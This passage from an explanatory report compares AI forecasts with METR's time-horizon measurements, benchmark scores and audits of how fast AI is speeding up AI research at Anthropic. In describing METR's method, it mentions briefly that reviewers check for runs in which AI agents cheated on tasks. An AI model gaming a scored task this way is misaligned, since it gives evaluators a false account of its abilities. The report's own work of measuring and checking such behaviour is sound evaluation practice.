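Kwa chose three assumptions to make progress slower. The model leaves out time horizons, so they can't grow superexponentially. AIs never quite reach 100% automation, and extra work on one task can't make up for a shortage on another. A fourth assumption makes progress faster by letting research keep speeding up without limit if compute does.

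In his sensitivity analysis, only β and *v* moved the median date much, and the date fell after 2036 only when both β and 1/*v* were high. He concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before then, unless progress stalled or people deliberately slowed it.

### Detail against simplicity

The AI Futures Project argues for a detailed model on the grounds that its forecasters weigh all these considerations anyway, and a model lets other people see how and replace any guess with their own. A detailed model can also show what would happen if companies ran short of chips or if governments restricted them, which an extended trend line cannot. Forecasting what follows the AC also requires modeling research taste separately, and Kwa's model can't address that period.

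METR argues that every extra parameter is another guess, and that readers can't check 33 such guesses. More complex models can fit past data too closely, and their results can depend heavily on assumptions that nobody can test. Kwa found the larger model's ambition admirable and to some degree necessary. He mainly objected that it predicts automation from time horizons when researchers could collect data on automation itself.

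In the discussion of METR's model, one of the larger model's developers doubted that uplift data would give much narrower ranges. Kwa answered that if AIs could do at most 20% of the work at the start of 2025 and 37.5% a year later, automation was already rising too steeply for an AC to arrive as late as 2049. The developer replied that there was very little evidence about current uplift or its trend, and that the starting figure was out of date. The two agreed in conversation that uplift could plausibly become the better basis for forecasts by the end of 2026.

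Another reader asked why a narrower range should be an improvement, since a good model of an uncertain subject ought to give uncertain results. That criticism has some force. Kwa replaced *d* with the assumption that automation follows one particular S-shaped curve to the end. His model doesn't vary that assumption, so the results don't reflect the uncertainty about it. He acknowledged that his views were less certain than the model's output, which the developer had called implausibly confident about automation before 2040.

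The smaller model is still more useful than the larger one for finding out what a forecast date depends on. Anyone can work through it in a few minutes and see that the date depends on how fast effective compute is growing and how quickly that growth leads to automation. The larger model's developers also published a sensitivity analysis, but readers can't reproduce it by hand.

### Whether three agreeing methods are three pieces of evidence

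In August 2026 Kokotajlo was struck that his estimates based on time horizon, uplift and revenue had "independently" produced nearly the same date for the Automated Coder (AC). He had guessed the parameters without working out the results in his head, and the agreement made him slightly more confident.

The agreement is some evidence for the forecasts, because the three methods use different measurements and different guesses about what an AC requires, and their dates could have differed by ten years. A gross error in the required time horizon, for example, would probably have produced a date that didn't match the other two.

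All three methods produce a level of effective compute, which the same model converts into a date using the same forecasts of chips, staff and software progress. If those forecasts are too slow, all three dates are too late. The people choosing the parameters also already had views about when the AC would arrive. In a footnote, the AI Futures Project admits that these views may have unconsciously influenced the choices, and that Lifland had looked at the simple uplift model's results before setting his uplift parameters.

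If three estimates have equally large, uncorrelated errors, their average has an error 42% smaller than each one alone. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the reduction is only 7%. Nobody knows the correlation here, but a high one is more plausible than none because the estimates share a model and forecasters.

Forecasters who set their parameters separately, using their own projections of compute and software progress, would provide more independent evidence. METR's model is only a partial substitute, because Kwa based it on the larger one and took many of his numbers from other forecasts. The three methods also did not predict the later speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) called it "very unexpected" in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* and moved their forecasts earlier.

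## Coding benchmarks and task length compared with the forecasts

Most of the inputs to these models are guesses, but METR has measured time horizons since early 2025, and some of the predictions about them can now be checked. *AI 2027* also predicted mid-2025 scores on two public benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (the bug-fixing test) and OSWorld (basic tasks on a computer).

### How METR measures a time horizon

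To measure the length of a task, METR hires and times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have about five years' experience on average and get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or the time its quality testers took.

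An AI agent then makes six attempts at every task. Software scores the results, and METR's reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the researchers fit a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. If *t* is the length, *H* is the 50% horizon and *k* is the steepness of the curve, then

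chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/H)^k).

When *t* equals *H*, the chance is 50%. For a chance of 80%, (t/H)^k has to be 1/4, so the 80% horizon is H/4^(1/k).

OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes at release, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. Those figures make *k* about 0.8. On the same curve, GPT-5 would succeed at 26% of eight-hour tasks, and its 99% horizon would be about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

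These percentages are averages over many tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR times people who don't know the project, so it compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer.

### Version 1.1 and the faster trend

Estimates of the doubling time for task length have fallen since March 2025, when METR's original estimate was seven months. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Growth was still slower than he had thought possible, as he had seen reasonable arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025.

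METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, changed much of the test. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also switched to different software for running the tests, but this made little difference to the results. The new tasks had more effect on the trend:

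| Models included | Doubling time, original version | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The top row hardly changed because METR reused its old figures for pre-2023 models. In the other rows, part of the acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which makes the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

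The trend also depends on the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AIs by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AIs than 2-minute ones. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily. An AI's horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models' 50% horizons rose through the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so some of the fast growth in 2023 and 2024 may be due to how little difficulty varies across those tasks. This can't explain the growth since early 2025, because the horizons were already above 30 minutes by then.

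### The newest horizons and their error ranges

METR's estimates have become less precise as the models have improved:

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

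All but the last of these predate METR's March 2026 correction of a modelling mistake. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

The figures for Opus 4.6 come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The top of the model's range is about 12 times the bottom, which is more than a year's growth at recent rates. The range is so wide because there were almost no tasks left that the model couldn't solve. Cotra, who works at METR, counted 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in version 1.1 and had to estimate the times for the rest.

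In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on this task set. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. Harder tasks are slow and expensive to produce. According to a reply in the discussion of *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, METR's incomplete set of human timings took several researcher-years, and most work that takes a person more than 16 hours isn't fully self-contained.

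In November, METR added much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. After version 1.1 came out, *METR Time Horizons* (2026) had predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of companies' computing budgets, but it had not slowed by November.

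The doubling time is more trustworthy than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler recalculated both while allowing for errors in the human timings. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a consistent timing error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. METR may also have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which might affect the doubling time too, but ErnestScribbler could not test for this.

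### Time horizons compared with AI 2027

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project compared METR's 80% horizons with a central trajectory from its original model, chosen from the simulations that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027. Horizons were growing 1.04 times as fast as in that trajectory, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve first displayed on the scenario's website, which the team had drawn incorrectly. In August 2025, one reader had relied on the incorrect curve in a reply to tdo, arguing that GPT-5's 25-minute horizon was strong evidence against the superexponential model because the graph showed four hours by the end of the year.

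The figure of 1.04 is the fairer test of the forecast because the dates came from the simulation. But it covers a period in which the predictions from different curves are almost the same. With the forecasters' median doubling time of 4.5 months, the superexponential curve is only about 20% above the steady one a year after the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At the end of 2026, 22 months after the release, it is almost three times as high as the steady one.

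The central trajectory predicts an 80% horizon of about three work weeks, or 120 hours, for that date. Getting there from 15 minutes in February 2025 takes almost nine doublings, or one every two and a half months. METR's latest estimate is a doubling every 3.6 months.

The 50% horizon was about four times the 80% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and five and a half times for GPT-5. If GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is a working week, similar ratios would put its 80% horizon at roughly 7 to 10 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives 26.7 hours for the best models at the start of September, inferred from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

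If horizons double every 3.6 months, they will reach 120 hours in spring 2027 on the higher estimate and late 2027 on the lower one. Public models will therefore almost certainly miss the prediction, by a few months to a year. They are even further behind the forecast from the newer AI Futures Model, which gives an 80% horizon of about a year by the end of 2026 when its developers adjust it by hand to match the scenario's pace.

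### SWE-bench Verified and extra attempts

*AI 2027* predicted that coding agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. The AI Futures Project puts the starting score at 72% and the best result at 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1, so AIs made less than a fifth of the predicted gain. The best score at the end of 2025 was 81%, which was still below the prediction for the middle of the year. (Forecasters in a separate survey were also too optimistic about this benchmark.)

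*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a LessWrong post, assessed the scenario much more favorably. It used Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 82%, from the end of September, to argue that the scenario was late by weeks, not months. Anthropic got this score by having the model attempt each problem several times in parallel and using a scoring model to choose an answer. The post counted the score because a benchmark measures ability, not cost, and because earlier models could not have achieved the same result at any price.

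One commenter objected that the extra attempts might cost more than paying a person to fix the bug, and that the scoring model might not work on software outside the benchmark. Both are good reasons to doubt that the higher score would carry over to ordinary programming. Still, a system that chooses its own answer without seeing the benchmark's tests has solved the problem, and a customer might pay for that.

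The comparison has to use the same method at both ends, though, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already scored 70.3% with extra attempts. By the commenter's estimate, AIs then gained about 12 points in six months, while the scenario had predicted about 15 in five. That is two-thirds of the predicted pace, and progress was much slower in the four months after Claude Sonnet 4, at 1.8 points. Counting extra attempts makes the forecast look more accurate, but it was still too fast.

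### OSWorld

The forecast for computer use was closer. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 65% on OSWorld by mid-2025, compared with 38% for OpenAI's Operator and about 70% for a typical skilled person. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 61% at the end of September. On 3 October, Agent S3, a system that chose among ten attempts by GPT-5, reached 70%.

By then the benchmark had a corrected version, OSWorld-Verified, which the new scores come from. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 28% to 36% on it, but Operator's fell from 38% to 31%, so it isn't clear that the new version is easier. One commenter thought it was easier and estimated that the best system would have scored about 56% on the original, which would mean two-thirds of the predicted gain had happened. If the versions are equally hard and extra attempts count, the predicted score came only about a month late.

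### Large projects that are easy to check

AIs can complete some software projects that are much longer than their measured horizons. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt estimated that in March 2026 the 50% horizon was already between a month and several years for software projects that are easy and cheap to check and don't need many new ideas. He put this at about 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks, though he had expected a gap of only about four times. For example, Claude wrote a C compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer, with almost no human help.

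The AI first writes a large set of tests. It then works on the software for as long as its budget allows, running the tests and fixing what fails, so a bad decision usually wastes some time without ruining the project. Developers can also use automatic checks to train AIs on this kind of work, but Greenblatt thinks the AIs' ability to check their own work as they go matters more.

Greenblatt tried this on two projects that he thought would take a person between 3 and 30 years. With an hour or two of written guidance and occasional reminders to keep going, his system of AI agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. One of the programs matched or nearly matched a complex commercial product in some respects, but it had bugs, missing features and poor code. He also asked the system to improve some AI research software that was already well optimised, and it made between a few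 days' and just over a week's worth of progress, because it was bad at finding ideas and deciding which to pursue.

Greenblatt thinks horizons on easily checked projects are already growing superexponentially, because an AI that can find and fix its own mistakes can keep working on a project of almost any length. This would be a real example of the effect Lifland had assumed. But Greenblatt inferred it from a few demonstrations, and his estimate of the current horizon spans a very wide range. He also expected the 90% horizon on such projects to still be only hours or days at the end of 2026.

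Most AI research is much harder to check than these projects and depends more on judgement. Greenblatt found that AIs' judgement was often poor and was improving much more slowly than their ability to carry out long tasks. He thought that very high performance on easily checked projects would speed up AI research moderately, until something else held it back.

### Passing tests and doing an engineer's job

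METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, so they leave out much of what programmers do. In METR's original study, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. Those models are now old, but passing tests still doesn't guarantee that a project can use the code. Maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, either for poor code or for ignoring the project's conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026).

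Horizons are even shorter on companies' internal work. Greenblatt guessed in March that they were two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. Using OpenAI's and Google's figures about their own work, Naam finds a much larger gap for 80% horizons. He calculates that horizons inferred from the same models' ECI scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Horizons on the original *AI 2027* trajectory are more than 110 times as long as either company's. His September comparison implies an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI.

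This is the most direct challenge to using time horizons to forecast automation, but an 80% horizon on real work is sensitive to tasks that can't be done. If more than a fifth of a company's tasks are impossible, or too vague for anyone to complete, no AI can reach 80% on the whole set, however good it is at the rest. Naam's critics raised the problem of impossible tasks, which could explain a large part of the gap. There is still evidence that ordinary work is harder for AIs than METR's tasks.

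METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the time-horizon method to areas such as self-driving and computer use. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, so a horizon of one working week on software tasks doesn't imply the same horizon in other domains.

METR's November update included tasks that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked AIs to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. AIs also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks that are easy to check, but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development.

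The original coding forecast allowed for this difference, though FutureSearch's estimate of how long AIs would take to learn to cope with vague instructions and a lack of tests was three times Lifland's. Evidence from 2026 supports FutureSearch's view that this was a major obstacle, but no one has measured how quickly AIs are overcoming it.

### Which forecasts were too fast and which too slow

| Forecast | Result | Verdict |
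|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified at 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5%, then 81% by the end of the year | Too fast |
| OSWorld at 65% by mid-2025 | 61–70% by early October, on the corrected version | Slightly too fast |
| *AI 2027*'s central trajectory for 80% horizons, up to February 2026 | 1.04 times the predicted pace | On time |
| The same trajectory, at three work weeks by the end of 2026 | Roughly 7 to 27 hours in September | Too fast |
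| 50% horizons doubling every seven months | Every 3.6 months | Too slow |
| Cotra's median 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026 | About 40 hours by November | Too slow |

The cautious forecasts in the last two rows underestimated progress by a wide margin. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour, a doubling every seven months would have brought the 50% horizon to 40 hours in spring 2028. GPT-6 Astra reached that level about a year and a half earlier. Cotra's January 2026 forecast allowed for some acceleration, since the long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, but she gave only about a 20% chance to a horizon above 40 hours. By early March, after Opus 4.6, she no longer found it plausible that AIs would fail half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of the year.

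## Experiments, surveys and audits of how much AI speeds up AI research

*AI 2027* depends on a feedback loop in which AI helps to build better AI. In the scenario, AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic research about 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. Benchmarks can't test this figure, because a model that passes week-long tasks may still save its developers little time. Researchers have tried to measure the speed-up more directly with randomised trials, staff surveys and an audit inside Anthropic. Their results range from a slowdown of almost a fifth to a twelvefold gain, partly because the studies measured different kinds of speed.

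### From faster coding to faster progress

A gain in coding speed leads to a smaller gain in research labour, a still smaller one in algorithmic progress, and the smallest in overall progress. Thomas Kwa estimated the first of these reductions in a note that METR (2026) published in July. Anthropic had reported an eightfold increase in the code its staff produced. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, a standard economic formula called Cobb-Douglas gives a 2.83-fold (8^0.5) increase in research labour.

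The next step comes from Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She assumes that labour and computing power are about equally important to research, so algorithmic progress speeds up by the square root of the labour uplift. Adding Jurkovic's assumption that algorithms account for half of overall progress completes the calculation:

| Coding | Research labour | Algorithmic progress | Overall progress |
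|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.4x | 1.2x | 1.1x |
| 4x | 2x | 1.4x | 1.2x |
| 8x | 2.8x | 1.7x | 1.3x |
| 100x | 10x | 3.2x | 2.1x |

On these assumptions, AI would have to make coding almost 100 times as fast to double overall progress. The scenario's 1.9x speedup in algorithmic research would require a labour uplift of 3.6 and would make overall progress about 1.45 times as fast.

The table also covers only the start of a speed-up. Researchers who work faster use up the easy ideas sooner, and each later improvement takes more work. Cotra estimates that to double overall progress, AI must at first make research labour 4 to 9 times as fast, and may need to make it around 10 times as fast after several months at the new pace. She compares a tenfold speed-up to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people wouldn't have the same effect,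 because large teams spend much of their time coordinating.

Kwa found every formula he tried gave a labour uplift above 2, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. He argued that if other work were a strict bottleneck, staff would have no use for more than twice as much code, since even instant coding would only double the time they have for everything else. One reader of Kwa's post suggested instead that companies may now test many more ideas in code but still find good ones about as often as before. Kwa presented his conclusion as his own opinion and said others at METR disagreed.

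### METR's two trials

A randomised trial avoids having to convert lines of code into research. In METR's trials, experienced developers listed tasks on their own open-source projects, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI for each one. They recorded how long the work took. METR (2026) published the results of the follow-up in February, alongside those of the original trial:

| Trial | Effect of AI on task time | Confidence interval | Speed with AI |
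|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer | 0.84x |
| From August 2025, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 1.22x |
| From August 2025, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer | 1.04x |

The follow-up covered more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. Its results look like an improvement on early 2025, but both of its intervals include zero effect.

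METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because the study missed many of the people and tasks that would have shown it. More developers refused to take part if it meant doing half of their work without AI. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably discouraged others. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

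An invented example shows how much this could matter. A developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours, and AI makes three of them ten times as fast without affecting the rest. With AI, the ten tasks take a total of 73 hours instead of 100, a speed-up of 1.37x. If the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the measured effect is zero.

METR notes that only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing, which limits the error. But the timings also had problems. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, and some did more thorough work when they had AI. One didn't finish any of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR therefore called the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change since early 2025.

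The trials are also indirect evidence about *AI 2027*, since the scenario's prediction is about researchers at a leading company who use unreleased models. They do show that public tools weren't making skilled programmers several times as fast in early 2025. The later trial can't rule out a speedup that large for the people who use AI most.

METR has considered running shorter experiments that pay developers more, and returning to tasks that the researchers choose. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or without AI. That would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part.

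### Anthropic's staff surveys

Surveys don't require anyone to give up AI, but respondents have to guess how long their work would have taken without it. According to the AI Futures Project, the average uplift reported by Anthropic's staff rose from 1.25x to 4x in the seven months to April 2026. In October, staff who answered informal Slack polls with emoji reactions put it as high as 12x.

It isn't clear what the 4x measures. The AI Futures Project treated it as coding uplift. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered it as a gain in overall labour, and asked Anthropic how it had worded the question and how long people had spent answering. In the table above, a fourfold gain in coding makes algorithmic progress 1.4 times as fast, while the same gain in overall labour makes it twice as fast, which would put Anthropic about eight months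 ahead of *AI 2027*.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, it reported a median uplift of 2x and a mean above 3x among its heaviest users of AI. Hjalmar Wijk of METR, whom wunan quotes on LessWrong, suspected that these numbers were too high and pointed out that, at face value, they put progress ahead of even the most aggressive scenarios. In May, METR (2026) also criticised the survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, framing and coarse questions.

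That month METR (2026) published its own survey, in which the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4x to 2x, depending on the question. The difference may arise because people use AI for less valuable tasks that they would otherwise have skipped. Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and expected 2.5x for March 2027.

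METR's original trial, which was under way in March 2025, found that developers using AI worked at 0.84 times their normal speed. The survey's figure of 1.3 is about 1.55 times as high, though the two aren't strictly comparable because the survey covered different people and asked about value rather than speed. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, the true figure behind their 4x would be about 2.6x.

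The answers also more than tripled in seven months, which a constant bias couldn't explain. Staff would have had to become much worse at judging their own work, or the survey would have had to change. The rise is therefore better evidence than the level of the answers, though a poll that people answer with an emoji can't be reliably compared with the earlier surveys.

### OpenAI's question about trade-offs

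OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep using its newest models instead of going back to its December 2025 model, GPT-5.2. Tadepalli (2026) reports in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its headcount. He converts both answers into a labour uplift of about 1.3x.

The headcount figure follows if a team's speed grows with the square root of its size. A team that loses 40% of its members works at about 77% of its former speed (√0.6). To compensate, the newest models would have to make the remaining members about 1.3 times as fast (1/0.77).

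The same rule gives strange results for large uplifts. A sevenfold speedup is worth 49 times the headcount, so a company with that uplift should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its AI. By Tadepalli's calculation, it should also prefer losing 91% of its experiment compute to losing its AI. He doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree to either. He also suspects that asking for answers in multiples encourages high ones, since someone who says "12x" might hesitate to claim an improvement of 1,100%.

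He also describes how he could have made the same mistake. He wrote an explainer of METR's report on Anthropic in eight hours, and thinks it would have taken a working week without AI. That is a fivefold speed-up, but on a single task that was unusually well suited to AI.

OpenAI's wording is better than asking for a multiple because researchers have to consider something they value. But people dislike giving up colleagues and chips they already have, so their answers could be too low. The comparison with GPT-5.2 also leaves out whatever that model was already contributing. If GPT-5.2 made researchers 1.5 times as fast, for example, the total uplift would be almost 2x. Still, a model from late 2025 is a sensible baseline for explaining a speed-up that began then.

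### METR's audit of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. Wijk, who had doubted the survey figures, was one of the report's four lead authors. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, on pretraining, reinforcement learning, training compute, headcount and AI use.

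METR called this access unprecedented, but its staff couldn't browse Anthropic's systems freely. They had to request each item, and Anthropic refused a few requests as too sensitive, according to *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (Park, 2026), a summary in Korean. They worked on Anthropic's computers and took no payment, apart from free use of its models for the analysis. The contract also included a check on how Anthropic divides its compute, but Anthropic dropped it.

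METR defines acceleration as the ratio of the new growth rate to the old one. If a score used to rise by 15 points a year and now rises by 30, the acceleration is 2. For a quantity that grows by a multiple each year, the growth rates are calculated with logarithms. Going from threefold to ninefold growth a year is therefore also an acceleration of 2, because a ninefold increase used to take two years and now takes one.

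It then separates the total acceleration from the part due to AI. In METR's made-up example, a quantity used to double each year and now grows ninefold a year, but would grow threefold a year if the company had no AI. The total acceleration is log 9/log 2, or 3.2, and the acceleration due to AI is log 9/log 3, or 2. METR can measure the old and new growth rates, but has to guess the growth rate without AI.

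The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Until October 2025, the best score rose by 15 points a year. After that it rose by 29 points a year, or 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true ratio were 1.3 or 3.

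METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of it as of October 2026. AI's share for the whole preceding year is probably lower, because METR thinks other factors contributed to the speed-up in late 2025 and AI's contribution grew over time. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

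Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. The public version is a shortened form of a report of about 100 pages. METR disclosed what kinds of evidence were missing and said much of it was open to more than one interpretation. It also conceded that readers have to rely on its judgement more than they should. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the audit or see the full report, notes that the reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI were redacted.

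### How firm the twofold estimate is

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the AECI estimate varied between 1.1 and 2.9 when METR tried other ways of analysing the data. Including models from all developers lowered it from 1.9 to 1.4. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 is probably too high. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the other companies' scores a poor standard for judging its progress.

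A single large model can also look like a change in the trend. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the old trend in spring 2026, while Claude Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, scored only about one point above it. A one-time gain of six points from a bigger model would raise a year's progress from 15 points to 21, or 1.4 times the old rate, but the next year's would return to 15.

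According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone looking only at public models could still argue for a jump at Mythos and no other change, but the scores of Anthropic's unreleased internal models rule that out. Including the newer internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph without the smaller Sonnet models. A jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate fitted the data quite well. This may be a better description than a single bend in October 2025, and it would mean that the lasting acceleration is somewhat below twofold. It still leaves a substantial change in the trend.

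An acceleration can also have causes other than AI doing research. Epoch AI had previously found faster progress on three of four measures of capability, apparently because of reasoning models, which people developed mostly without much help from AI. METR's old growth rate is measured from March 2024, so it already includes much of the gain from early reasoning models, but later improvements in reinforcement learning could have had a similar effect.

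### What Anthropic had said in August

The audit also showed that Anthropic described the same evidence differently in public and in private. Its public risk report of August said that AI had sped up its research significantly, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the speedup might plausibly have passed 2. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the main indicators in the private version.

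The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at AI-driven progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. The threshold applies to overall progress, and the policy notes that doubling researchers' productivity isn't the same as doubling that pace. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought the company could plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July.

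Cotra read the November audit as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed. The public statement in August was consistent with the private estimate, but readers would have learned more if they had been told that the figure was close to 2.

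### From a twofold acceleration to 1.7x

To compare METR's result with *AI 2027*, Lifland and his colleagues estimated that the part of the acceleration due to AI was 1.7x. At twice its old pace, Anthropic makes one additional year of progress per year. If AI accounts for 80% of that addition, the company would have made 1.2 years of progress without AI, and 2/1.2 is about 1.67. Dividing the acceleration on a logarithmic scale instead gives 2^0.8, or about 1.74. Both results round to 1.7.

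The result depends on both of METR's numbers:

| Total acceleration | If AI causes 80% of it | If AI causes 50% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (a value METR wouldn't find surprising) | 1.23x | 1.13x |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.30x | 1.17x |
| 2 (METR's central judgement) | 1.67x | 1.33x |
| 3 (a value METR wouldn't find surprising) | 2.14x | 1.50x |

Lifland and colleagues calculate that 1.7x is five months ahead of the scenario, in which OpenBrain doesn't reach that pace until spring 2027. The scenario does have a 1.9x speed-up by the end of 2026, but that figure applies only to algorithmic research, while the 1.7x applies to all progress. If algorithms account for half of progress, the scenario's overall speed-up at the end of 2026 is 1.45x.

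That conversion is also uncertain. If algorithms account for 80% of progress, the highest of the later estimates, the scenario's 1.9x becomes an overall speed-up of about 1.7x, and Anthropic would be only a month or two early. If AI caused just half of a twofold acceleration, the company's speed-up would be 1.33x, slightly behind the scenario on either assumption. METR's finding shows that a speed-up of roughly the predicted size, which few forecasters had expected so soon, is plausible, but the claim of a five-month lead is much less certain.

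In August, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive, the forecasters' own model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7x or more in November. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year, according to Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz found it surprising that so many people were surprised. Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September. The AI Futures Project moved its AGI forecasts much earlier, mostly because of the audit.

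### Labour or compute for experiments

Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings in his explainer but became less comfortable with them over the next two weeks. His main objection is that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but said much less about compute for experiments. A company can train its final models with no more chips than expected and still give its researchers far more for testing ideas.

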